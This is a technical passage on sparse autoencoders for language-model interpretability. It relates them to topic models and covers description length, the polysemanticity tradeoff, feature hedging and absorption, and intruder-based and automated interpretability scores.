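where a larger $\beta$ means weaker contributions. Another assumption is that directions do not vary within a topic, so every contribution from topic $k$ points exactly along $\mu_k$. The embedding is then $W\mathbf{a}$ plus noise, where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $\mathbf{a}$ lists the topics' strengths. This is the SAE's decoder without its offset. The remaining assumption is that the strengths of different topics are independent once the document's proportions are known.

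Girrbach and Akata then write the strengths as $\mathbf{a} = s\theta$ and look for the most probable $s$ and $\theta$ given the embedding $D$. Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It minimises

$$\frac{\|D - W\mathbf{a}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes the last two terms. The total strength then has an exponential distribution, so larger totals are steadily less probable, and every set of proportions is equally likely. Because the proportions sum to one, $s$ is simply the sum of the strengths, $\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$. What remains is

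$$\frac{\|D - W\mathbf{a}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \beta\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss from the first section, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. In the toy example, $\lambda$ was 0.01. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is also 0.01, then $\beta$ is 0.5, which amounts to expecting an average total strength of 2.

### What the assumptions cost

The derivation has a gap because it needs two different values of $\kappa$. Replacing the topics' actual shares of the total strength with the proportions $\theta$ is a good approximation only when $\kappa$ is large, but the SAE penalty appears only when $\kappa$ is 1. For a document with proportions 0.7 and 0.3 and $\kappa$ at 100, the first topic's actual share has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around 0.7. With $\kappa$ at 1, the standard deviation is 0.32, so the share is a poor guide to the proportions. Keeping $\kappa$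 at 100 doesn't help, because the formula then contains $-99\log s$, which pulls the total strength towards $99/\beta$ rather than zero.

A simpler derivation reaches the same loss without the document's topic proportions. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Priors in Time* that the squared error of any SAE is a log-likelihood and its sparsity penalty is the logarithm of a prior, both up to sign and constants. Giving each latent's activity its own exponential prior produces the L1 penalty directly. A topic model is thus one of several accounts that lead to the SAE loss. The shared loss can't establish Girrbach and Akata's conclusion that latents are thematic components rather than monosemantic mechanisms that people can use for steering.

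In an SAE, a latent always adds the same direction, whereas an LDA topic about cinema can produce "film" in one place and "actor" in another. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used the image model DINOv3 to train an SAE variant that groups directions into blocks. The blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when they had room for sixteen. If concepts have that much internal variation, a standard SAE has to spread one concept over several latents.

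Independence follows automatically from the Poisson step, but it is unrealistic because some concepts regularly occur together. LDA has much the same limitation, which the correlated topic model was designed to remove. The derivation therefore links ordinary SAEs to LDA, not to the correlated topic model, where the conflicts between fit and human judgement are clearest. Girrbach and Akata suggest that SAEs with a hierarchy of latents could relax the independence assumption, but leave the formal connection for future work.

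They also treat the dictionary as fixed. SAE training learns the dictionary and the codes together, so it needs a rule to stop directions from growing longer while activities shrink. LDA needs no such rule because each topic's word probabilities sum to one.

### TopK autoencoders

Some newer SAEs keep only the $k$ most active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call this rule TopK. The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets L0 in advance by choosing $k$.

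For these SAEs, Girrbach and Akata no longer take the limit of many small contributions. With finitely many contributions, a topic may receive none, so its strength has a nonzero probability of being exactly zero. Finding the most probable set of active topics would then require searching all possible sets. Their text SAE has 49,152 latents, and there are more than $10^{114}$ ways to choose 32 of them. A TopK encoder picks one set directly, and the derivation treats this as an approximation to the search. It replaces the prior on strengths with a fixed number of active latents, which makes the link to the topic model looser than in the L1 case.

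Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem to find the code for each activation, while an SAE encoder computes the code in one pass and may find a worse one. Two SAEs with the same dictionary can therefore have different reconstruction errors. A new architecture may fit better because its encoder computes more accurate codes, even if its dictionary is no different.

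### The counterparts

| Topic model | SAE | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Latent | A topic has word probabilities; a latent has a direction, which can include negative numbers |
| Number of topics, K | Width | 50 to 150 in the 2009 study; thousands to millions in SAEs |
| Document | Activation vector | For a language model, usually one vector per token |
| Topic proportions | Activities of the latents | Proportions sum to one; activities need not, and most are zero |
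| Dirichlet prior | Sparsity penalty or TopK rule | LDA gives every topic some share of a document |
| Held-out likelihood | Reconstruction error on new activations | The error ignores how much information the code carries |
| Model family, such as LDA | Architecture, such as TopK | SAE architectures can differ in the encoder alone |

Sparsity matters most for the evidence that follows. An SAE's reconstruction error can fall because it has more latents or because more of them are active on each input. The 2009 study varied K, the number of topics, which corresponds to the number of latents. It had no equivalent of raising L0, the number of latents active on each input, so its results offer no direct precedent for how raising L0 affects interpretability.

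The two models also differ in size relative to their input. LDA compresses a vocabulary of thousands of words into perhaps a hundred topics, and the number of topics, K, limits how well it can fit. An SAE's dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE with 1,024 latents could reconstruct any vector of 512 numbers exactly, using one latent for each number's positive values and another for its negative values. These latents would only copy the original neurons. Sparsity rules out this solution because up to 512 latents would be active at once.

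Another difference is that a topic comes with a list of probable words a person can read, while a latent's direction is a list of numbers with no meaning on its own. Girrbach and Akata therefore had to learn a word distribution for each latent after training. They then merged the latents into 50 to 500 topics, which a language model rated as more coherent than those of eight neural topic models. Neither step is part of the derivation, so the coherence result does not test the derivation.

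In LDA, all the words in a document share its topic proportions. An SAE trained on a language model codes each token separately, as if each were its own document. Yet Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at up to 500 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80 percent of the variance in the current one. They also found that activations span more dimensions later in a text, although the SAE objective assumes the same distribution of sparsity at every position. The Gaussian noise in the likelihood may be a reasonable model of a single activation, but the objective ignores most of the structure connecting activations across a text.

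Researchers also expect an SAE to preserve the information the network uses. A topic model describes a collection of texts, and no network has to run on its reconstructions. Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on a loss-recovered scale, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. A high loss-recovered score can therefore accompany a large drop in performance, a problem that held-out likelihood doesn't have.

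### Perfect fit with one latent

Gao and colleagues also consider an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time. Its directions cover the whole space, so one of them always points exactly at the activation, and reconstruction is perfect. With an L0 of 1, it is ideal on both fit and sparsity, but it is only a lookup table. Two sentences about French cooking could activate two unrelated latents, and no latent would capture what they share.

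Nobody can build this SAE, but a milder version is possible wherever activations form a continuous shape. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and only one latent can be active at a time. Explained variance is 0.82 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 0.95 with 8, and 0.994 with 24. Adding latents divides the circle into smaller arcs without finding anything new.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until there were dozens. They worry that a large SAE could use its latents on common shapes like this instead of on rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million distinct features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. One reason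 for doubt is that the improvement stopped early when the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre.

### Charging for the code

Reconstruction errors at different widths are hard to compare even far from the extreme case. Gao and colleagues warn that a wider SAE can pass more information through its code, which makes a low error easier to reach. Identifying one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and one out of 65,536 takes 16. With 50 active latents, the wider SAE can use 800 bits to identify them, compared with 600 for the narrower one. This difference alone should reduce the error somewhat.

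Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved with every structural setting they increased, including width and the number of active blocks, and concluded that they could not use reconstruction to rank their models. Topic modellers have a similar difficulty choosing K, the number of topics. *A network approach to topic models* (Gerlach, Peixoto and Altmann, 2017) criticised LDA for having no proper way to choose K, and proposed a model that infers it from the data.

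One answer is to count the bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, and a code for each activation. With a large dataset the codes take up most of the bits, so the calculation leaves the decoder out. For each active latent, the code has to specify which one it is and how active it is. The description length of one activation is then at most about

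$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

where $M$ is the width and $B$ is the number of bits for each activity. They apply this to an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activity. The result is 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the original activation at the same precision would take 5,376. The SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance, so part of the saving comes from lost detail.

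Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the SAE with a lookup table that has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent is active, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by the 7 bits for the latent's activity. But their formula adds the two numbers, so the total should be 2,006. The lookup table still needs more bits than the SAE, though the gap is much smaller than the published figure suggests. The table would need vastly more bits if the calculation included the dictionary. Fel and colleagues do count the dictionary, spread over all the tokens it is used for, as well as the bits needed to correct the remaining error.

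To choose an SAE by description length, a researcher sets an acceptable error, trains SAEs of different widths that all reach it, and picks the one with the shortest code. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small, point-like fragments, and very wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest code learned pen strokes that several digits share. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires training a whole set of SAEs.

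Minimizing description length can also give a different answer from maximizing sparsity about when to add latents. Suppose two concepts each occur in 10 percent of inputs, independently. An SAE can use one latent per concept, or three latents, for the first concept alone, the second alone, and both together. The three-latent version lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 with no loss of accuracy, so it scores better on a sparsity objective. But it needs 0.95 bits per input to specify which latents are active, compared with 0.94 for two latents. If the concepts instead occur together in 8 percent of inputs, the three-latent version needs only 0.69 bits, so the extra latent shortens the description.

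In one respect, description length is a better counterpart to held-out likelihood than reconstruction error is. A full likelihood averages over all the codes that could have produced an activation, weighted by their prior probability, so a good fit raises the likelihood less if it relies on an improbable code. Description length includes a version of this penalty, which reconstruction error omits.

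It is less clear that the shortest code is also the easiest to understand. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports that a related measure, tried on synthetic data with a known number of underlying features, correctly picked out the dictionary of that size. But when Bricken and colleagues tried such a measure on a real language model later that year, it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. The pen strokes are encouraging, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged them by eye and did not test whether other people found them easier to understand.

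## Why might better reconstruction favour latents that mix concepts?

Neither reconstruction error nor description length measures whether a latent stands for one concept or several. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add this as a third quantity and ask how much fit an SAE must lose for each latent to represent only one concept. They find that the best-fitting SAE often has latents that mix concepts, because a single latent can cover two concepts that frequently occur together.

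### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

The theory assumes a model of how activations arise, much as LDA assumes a model of how documents arise. In this model, there is a fixed list of concepts, each with its own direction $\mathbf{v}_\ell$. Each concept is either fully present in an input or absent, and the input's activation is the sum of the directions of the set $S$ of concepts it contains, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_{\ell \in S} \mathbf{v}_\ell$.

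Mencattini and colleagues borrow two terms from information theory: rate, for which they use L0, and distortion, which is the reconstruction error. They define polysemanticity as

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i, \mathbf{v}_\ell)\right)$$

where $m$ is the width and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the sum. An equal mix of two concepts at right angles has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so it contributes 0.5. An equal mix of three contributes about 0.67.

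Calculating $P$ requires knowing the true concepts, so it can be done only on synthetic data. For real SAEs, Mencattini and colleagues checked whether existing interpretability scores behave as $P$ should, and none clearly did. An SAE whose latents all pointed at the same concept would get a perfect score of 0 but would not be a useful dictionary. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that people would be confused, because a latent that combines two concepts that nearly always occur together counts as mixed even though it may look coherent to a reader.

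### Which results need the toy assumptions?

The most general result is a monotonicity theorem. For a fixed class of SAEs of the same width, let $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ be the lowest L0 that any of them can reach with an error of at most $D_0$ and a polysemanticity of at most $P_0$. A stricter limit on polysemanticity cannot reduce this L0, because it can only remove SAEs from the set to choose from. For the same reason, a stricter limit cannot reduce the lowest error at a given L0.

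This theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts, so it explains little about mixing. It would also hold for an arbitrary requirement, such as that the first number in every latent's direction be positive. Mencattini and colleagues write that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch". This is stronger than what they prove, because the theorem allows reconstruction to stay just as good, and they acknowledge that for some data it does.

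To calculate the cost, they need two substantial assumptions. Concept directions must be orthogonal (at right angles), so that an error about one concept doesn't affect the others. Mixtures must also be all-or-nothing, so that a latent contains each concept either in full or not at all. A pure SAE then obeys a simple rule:

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

In a pure SAE, each active latent accounts for one concept and removes one unit of error, provided that it never fires for an absent concept or duplicates another latent. This leads to what Mencattini and colleagues call the rate tax. Suppose that inputs contain 1.2 concepts on average and a mixed SAE has an error of 0.2. A pure SAE needs an L0 of at least 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 to match that error, even if the mixed SAE has a lower L0.

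The third result is a formula for the error itself. It uses both of these assumptions and two more. One sets all offsets to zero. The other makes a pure SAE use the same directions in its encoder and decoder, which costs nothing, because they prove that some SAE of this kind is at least as good as any other pure one. If $\hat{S}$ is the set of concepts in the reconstruction, the error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|S| + |\hat{S}| - 2|S \cap \hat{S}|\,\right]$$

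This is the expected number of concepts that the SAE misses or wrongly adds. If an input contains A and C and the reconstruction contains A and B, the SAE has missed C and added B, so the error is 2.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, so their directions could not all be orthogonal. They varied the strength of a penalty for mixing concepts. At a given limit on L0, the SAEs with purer latents had higher reconstruction error, so the tradeoff does not depend on exact orthogonality.

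### A worked example

Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, and an SAE has only two latents, which can both be active at once. The encoder always picks the best latents for each input. The table compares the best pure dictionary, which has one latent for A and one for B, to a mixed dictionary that has one latent for A and B together and another for C.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error with A, B | Error with A+B, C |
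|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| C only | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.35** | **0.25** |

The pure dictionary makes an error whenever C is present, which is 35 percent of the time, while the mixed dictionary makes one whenever exactly one of A and B is present, which is 25 percent. If only A is present, for example, the error is 1 whether the mixed latent stays off and misses A or fires and wrongly adds B.

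Both dictionaries have an error of 1 on A with C and on B with C, so those rows cancel. Writing $p$ for the probability of an exact set, the mixed dictionary wins if

$$p_C + p_{ABC} > p_A + p_B$$

and here 0.25 is greater than 0.15. The probability of A and B without C does not appear, because both dictionaries reconstruct that case perfectly. It matters indirectly. It makes A and B the two most common concepts, so the best pure dictionary leaves out C, even though A and B seldom occur alone.

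Relaxing the toy assumptions changes the errors, but the mixed dictionary's error is still lower. A real SAE has an offset, which could add an average amount of C to every reconstruction and lower the pure dictionary's error to 0.23. A real SAE's latents can also be partly active, so the mixed latent could fire at half strength when only A is present. With both changes, the mixed dictionary's error falls to 0.12.

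The next table shows the effect of adding latents or changing the limit on how many can be active. A latent stays off when activating it would not reduce the reconstruction error.

| Latents | Active at most | Dictionary | Error | L0 | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | A, B | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | A+B, C | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | A, B, C | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | A+B, C, A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
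| 3 | 1 | A, B, C | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | A+B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1 | One for each combination | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

With three latents, of which up to two may be active at once, the pure dictionary has the lowest error of any all-or-nothing dictionary. It fails only when all three concepts are present. If only one may be active, it misses a concept whenever two are present, and the mixed dictionary does much better.

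In this theory, mixing comes from having too few latents or from allowing too few to be active. Relaxing either limit can improve both fit and purity. Adding a third latent to the mixed two-latent dictionary lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.05 and the polysemanticity from 0.25 to 0. With three latents, allowing two to be active instead of one has much the same effect, lowering the error from 0.20 to 0.05. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity tradeoff holds between SAEs under the same limits, so it does not imply that a better-fitting SAE under looser limits will be more mixed.

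Widening the dictionary can also make mixing worse. If only one latent can be active at a time, going from three latents to seven removes the remaining reconstruction error by giving every combination of concepts its own latent, but polysemanticity rises from 0.17 to 0.31. Here, fit improves at the expense of purity, as the strong form of the topic-model tradeoff predicts. Whether a wider dictionary is purer therefore depends on how strongly training forces sparsity.

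The pure dictionary's clear advantage with three latents depends on the all-or-nothing assumption. If directions could mix in small amounts, tilting the latents for A and B slightly towards C would reduce the error on the 5 percent of inputs that contain all three concepts. Slight mixing would therefore improve reconstruction overall until the SAE could use all three latents at once.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires changing the training data, not the architecture or the optimiser. That follows only if the SAE already has the lowest error possible for its width and L0. Real training may not reach that minimum, in which case better training could improve both fit and purity. Researchers can also change the width, and in the example the outcome depends entirely on it.

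### Feature hedging

The mixed dictionary with two latents merges A and B completely, but real SAEs more often mix concepts in unequal amounts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE is too narrow to give every concept its own latent, a latent for one concept tends to pick up part of another that has none. They attribute this "feature hedging" to the squared error, which is lower if the SAE gets both concepts partly right than if it gets one exactly right and ignores the other.

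They began with the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and two orthogonal concepts. In the table, X is the concept the latent mainly represents, and it is present in a quarter of inputs.

| Relationship | Y's frequency when X is present | Y's frequency when X is absent | What the latent picks up from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| Y occurs only with X | 20% | 0% | A positive amount |
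| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A positive amount, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount |

When Y occurred only with X, the latent's similarity to Y was about a quarter of its similarity to X. Raising the L1 penalty did not fix this, because Y never appeared without X, so including Y did not make the latent fire more often. For the positively and negatively correlated pairs, an SAE with two latents learned both concepts without mixing them, which supports the idea that SAEs mix concepts when they are too narrow.

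The negative case may be especially awkward for interpretation. Most concepts in language have little to do with one another and seldom appear together. A latent for French poetry could therefore contain a small negative component for Harry Potter. This example comes from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a study of SAEs whose L0 is too low.

To look for hedging in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma-2-2B. They then added one latent and continued training. They also trained the original SAE on the same additional text, so that any difference would be due to the new latent. The new latent came to respond to mentions of CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to stylesheets. This old latent had apparently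 been representing part of the stylesheet concept before the new one was added.

One of the 8,192 latents was bound to change the most, so the size of its change is weak evidence by itself. The close connection between the two concepts is better evidence. Chanin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 64 new latents at a time and subtracted the overlap they would expect with random directions. They still found hedging at every width they tried, though much less in wider SAEs.

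### Does correlation or joint occurrence cause hedging?

Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation, meaning that two concepts occur together more or less often than chance would predict. Mencattini and colleagues disagree, because the inequalities in their theory contain the raw probabilities that concepts occur together. These probabilities can be high for two common concepts even if the concepts occur together only by chance.

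Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide evidence both for and against the idea that an SAE will mix concepts merely because they occur together. They created five concepts, each present in 40 percent of inputs, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 when the correct value was 2. The SAE mixed the concepts only when they were correlated, even though two uncorrelated concepts still occurred together in 16 percent of inputs. But according to a theorem in the same paper, if an SAE has two latents and only one can be active, the best SAE will mix two concepts if they ever occur together.

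The likely explanation is the offset. The theorem assumes that the SAE has none, as do Mencattini and colleagues, but the SAE in the experiment had one. To see why this matters, suppose a latent fires exactly when X is present, always with a strength of 1. The reconstruction can include Y in two ways, through the offset, which applies to every input, and through the latent, which applies only when X is present. The squared error is lowest when the reconstruction contains the average amount of Y in each case:

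$$\text{offset} = P(Y \mid \text{not } X), \qquad \text{latent's share of } Y = P(Y \mid X) - P(Y \mid \text{not } X)$$

The latent's share is zero if the concepts are uncorrelated. For the four rows of the table above, the share is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which matches the direction of every result. In the independent case, the formula gives an offset of 0.2, the same value Chanin and colleagues found.

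Without an offset, the latent has to supply all of Y, so its share is $P(Y \mid X)$, which is zero only if the concepts never occur together. Each side is therefore right about its own model. SAEs normally have offsets, so correlation is probably the better guide in practice.

The disagreement also matters less for rare concepts. Two independent concepts that each appear in 1 percent of inputs appear together in only 0.01 percent, far too rarely for a combined latent to be worthwhile under the all-or-nothing assumption. Merging them would help only if they appeared together far more often than chance predicts, which would make them strongly correlated.

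An SAE with a latent for each of two concepts can sometimes keep them separate even when they are strongly correlated. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty must satisfy, without assuming how the data were generated. Under these conditions, the concepts can keep separate latents if each still varies over its full range when the other is off. The outcome therefore depends on which combinations of concepts the data contain as well as how common they are.

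### Feature absorption

Some concepts occur only alongside another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, as do many other words. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs handle such hierarchies badly, even when they have enough latents for every concept.

In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent fired on most words that start with S, so "starts with S" seemed a good description. But it did not fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

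The researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the activations that represents starting with S. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the classifier's direction as the S latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's tendency to answer that "short" starts with S. After they removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off had little effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the general concept of starting with S.

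Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose the general concept $f_1$ is present in 25 percent of inputs, and the specific concept $f_2$ in 5 percent, always together with $f_1$. If each concept has a clean latent, both latents fire when both concepts are present, and the average total activity is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. The specific latent's direction can instead be $f_1 + f_2$, while the general latent's encoder computes $f_1 - f_2$, so the general latent switches off when $f_2$ is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent fires at a time, and the average total activity falls to 0.25.

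Chanin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, every step from the clean solution towards full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the error unchanged. In their proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer as it absorbs the general concept. If every direction must have length one, the latent has to fire more strongly to compensate, but absorption still lowers the penalty by about 0.03, compared with 0.05 without that constraint.

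Weaker versions of this effect occur when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. When Chanin and colleagues let this happen 5 percent of the time, the general latent still fired when both concepts were present, but at only about two-thirds of its usual strength. Dorrell's conditions imply that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty cannot contain clean hierarchies, because a latent that fires only when another is already firing violates those conditions unless both have the same direction.

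The worked example also shows a version of absorption. With the dictionary A+B, C, A and one active latent, the latent for A fires when A appears alone but not when B is also present. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption can still improve their fit by freeing an active latent to represent something else.

Hedging is worse in narrower SAEs. Absorption requires enough latents for both the general and the specific concept, and Chanin and colleagues measured more of it in wider SAEs. Widening an SAE can therefore replace one problem with the other. The two problems may also look different to someone reading the latents. Hedging adds a little of another concept to a latent, which might show up as odd examples. With absorption, a latent's most active examples can all fit its description, because the problem is that the latent fails to fire on other examples that also fit.

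### Are these the same causes as in topic models?

Chang and colleagues tentatively blamed fine-grained topics, overfitting in pLSI and, for the correlated topic model, intruders drawn from related topics.

The suggestion about fine-grained topics is almost the opposite of hedging, which occurs when there are too few units and should lessen as more are added. Topic models may have a similar problem when they have few topics, since a model with ten topics has to fit all of a collection's themes into those ten. That could be why the philosophy students did better on LDA with about 50 topics than with 10, a range the 2009 study did not cover.

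Absorption is closer to the explanation about fine-grained topics, because in both cases specific units take over from general ones. But a fine-grained topic can be consistent and still too narrow for people to recognise, whereas absorption leaves gaps in a general latent. LDA is also less likely to produce such gaps, because it gives every topic some share of each document and doesn't limit how many can be active.

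Hedging and absorption differ from overfitting, which comes from having too little data for the number of parameters. Both lower the SAE's expected loss on the true distribution, so more data would not remove them. Chanin and colleagues trained their toy SAEs on 100 million examples and still found absorption. Testing on new activations would not reveal the problem either, since a mixed dictionary can have lower error there too.

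Correlation may have distorted the test in the 2009 study, while in SAEs it changes the latents themselves. It could in principle change topics too, if LDA merged two themes that regularly occur together. The correlated topic model learns such relationships, so it should be less likely to merge them. If merging were the main reason for incoherent topics, this model's topics should have been more coherent than LDA's, but they were less coherent.

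Chang and colleagues also found that people tended to do worse on topics whose words have many dictionary senses, with a correlation of −0.235. A topic can therefore seem incoherent because its words are ambiguous on their own, even if the documents it came from share a clear theme. This problem has no direct counterpart in SAEs, because people usually judge a latent from passages of text, where the context can settle which sense of a word applies.

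## How is the interpretability of a latent measured?

The polysemanticity measure of Mencattini and colleagues works only on synthetic data, so researchers who study a real language model have to test whether a reader can make sense of a latent. In one test, the reader tries to pick out a text that doesn't activate the latent from among texts that do, much like the word intrusion test for a topic's top words. In a more common test, a language model describes the latent, and researchers check how well the description predicts which texts activate it.

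### An intruder test for latents

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts word intrusion to SAEs. A judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

The test uses passages instead of single words because many latents fire on several tokens in a passage. Markers highlight the tokens that activate the latent. In the intruder, they highlight about as many tokens, chosen at random, so a reader can't identify it by counting markers. Their placement could still help. If a latent fires only on units of measurement, a marker on "of" or "the" looks wrong even to someone who hasn't worked out what the other four texts share.

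To choose the activating texts, Paulo and Belrose sorted each latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles, and drew all four texts from the same decile. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested four SAEs, each trained on a different layer of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The SAEs have about 32,000 latents and use the TopK rule with 32 active at a time. The researchers were the human judges. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time for 56 latents in the 2025 preprint, and 64 percent of the time for 105 latents in the conference version. Accuracy was 78 percent for the most strongly activating texts. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

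The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores ranked the latents much as people's scores did. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.85 for the first 56 latents and 0.83 for all 105. People scored higher than the model on most latents, so the model was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27 percent of intruders.

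The human results are less solid than those for topic models. The judges had designed the test themselves, whereas Chang and colleagues used paid workers with no stake in the result. The judges also saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent. With 15 sets and a true accuracy of 64 percent, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the score for any one latent is imprecise.

The study can't show whether interpretability falls as fit improves, because all four SAEs have the same width and L0. The conference version also applies the method to SAEs for larger models, including one for Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of 57. But for these SAEs, Paulo and Belrose report only how well different scoring methods agree, not how many intruders the judges found.

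*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later intruder study, doesn't fill the gap because it samples latents by how often they fire, not by the width or L0 of the SAE. It examines 141 latents from a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and reports that almost none of the frequently active latents were clearly interpretable. This could matter for L0 because the average latent fires on a share of inputs equal to L0 divided by width, so raising L0 at a fixed width makes latents fire more often on average. If frequent latents are also harder to recognise in language models, intruder accuracy should fall as L0 rises, but results from a protein model are weak evidence for that.

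### Strong and weak activations

Intruders were harder to find among weakly activating texts. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, though it was above chance in every decile. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75 percent even in the bottom deciles.

Word intrusion uses only a topic's five most probable words, so it has no equivalent of the lower deciles. The 2009 study's average model precision of 0.65 to 0.80 is therefore more fairly compared with the 78 percent for strong activations than with the overall 64 percent. On that comparison, latents and topics seem about equally recognisable, but the judges and materials differed too much to support a firm conclusion.

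Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If a latent only detects whether one concept is present, strong and weak examples should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, succeeded 51 percent of the time when it had to pick out a text from the lowest decile among texts from the highest. When it had to pick out a text from the highest decile among texts from the lowest, it succeeded only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers concluded that most latents can't be both all-or-nothing and monosemantic. Some may represent a matter of degree, but that doesn't neatly explain why the judge was so much better at picking out the weak example than the strong one.

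### Describing a latent, then predicting it

The automated interpretability score goes back to 2023 work at OpenAI by Steven Bills and colleagues, who used one language model to explain the neurons of another. They gave the first model texts that activated a neuron, and it generated a short description. A language model then predicted from the description how strongly each token in new texts would activate the neuron. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so later versions use simpler tasks. In detection, a language model predicts whether a text contains any token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent.

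Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection in SAEBench:

1. Pick 1,000 latents at random from those that ever fire.
2. For each latent, collect the texts that activate it most, plus others sampled with probability proportional to their activation. Each text is 128 tokens long.
3. Highlight the activating tokens and have GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, write a description.
4. Prepare 14 test texts without highlights: two of the most activating, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten chosen at random.
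5. Give a judge the description and the shuffled texts, and ask which ones activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct answers, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{active texts accepted} + \text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all test texts}}$$

A text counts as active if the latent fires anywhere in it.

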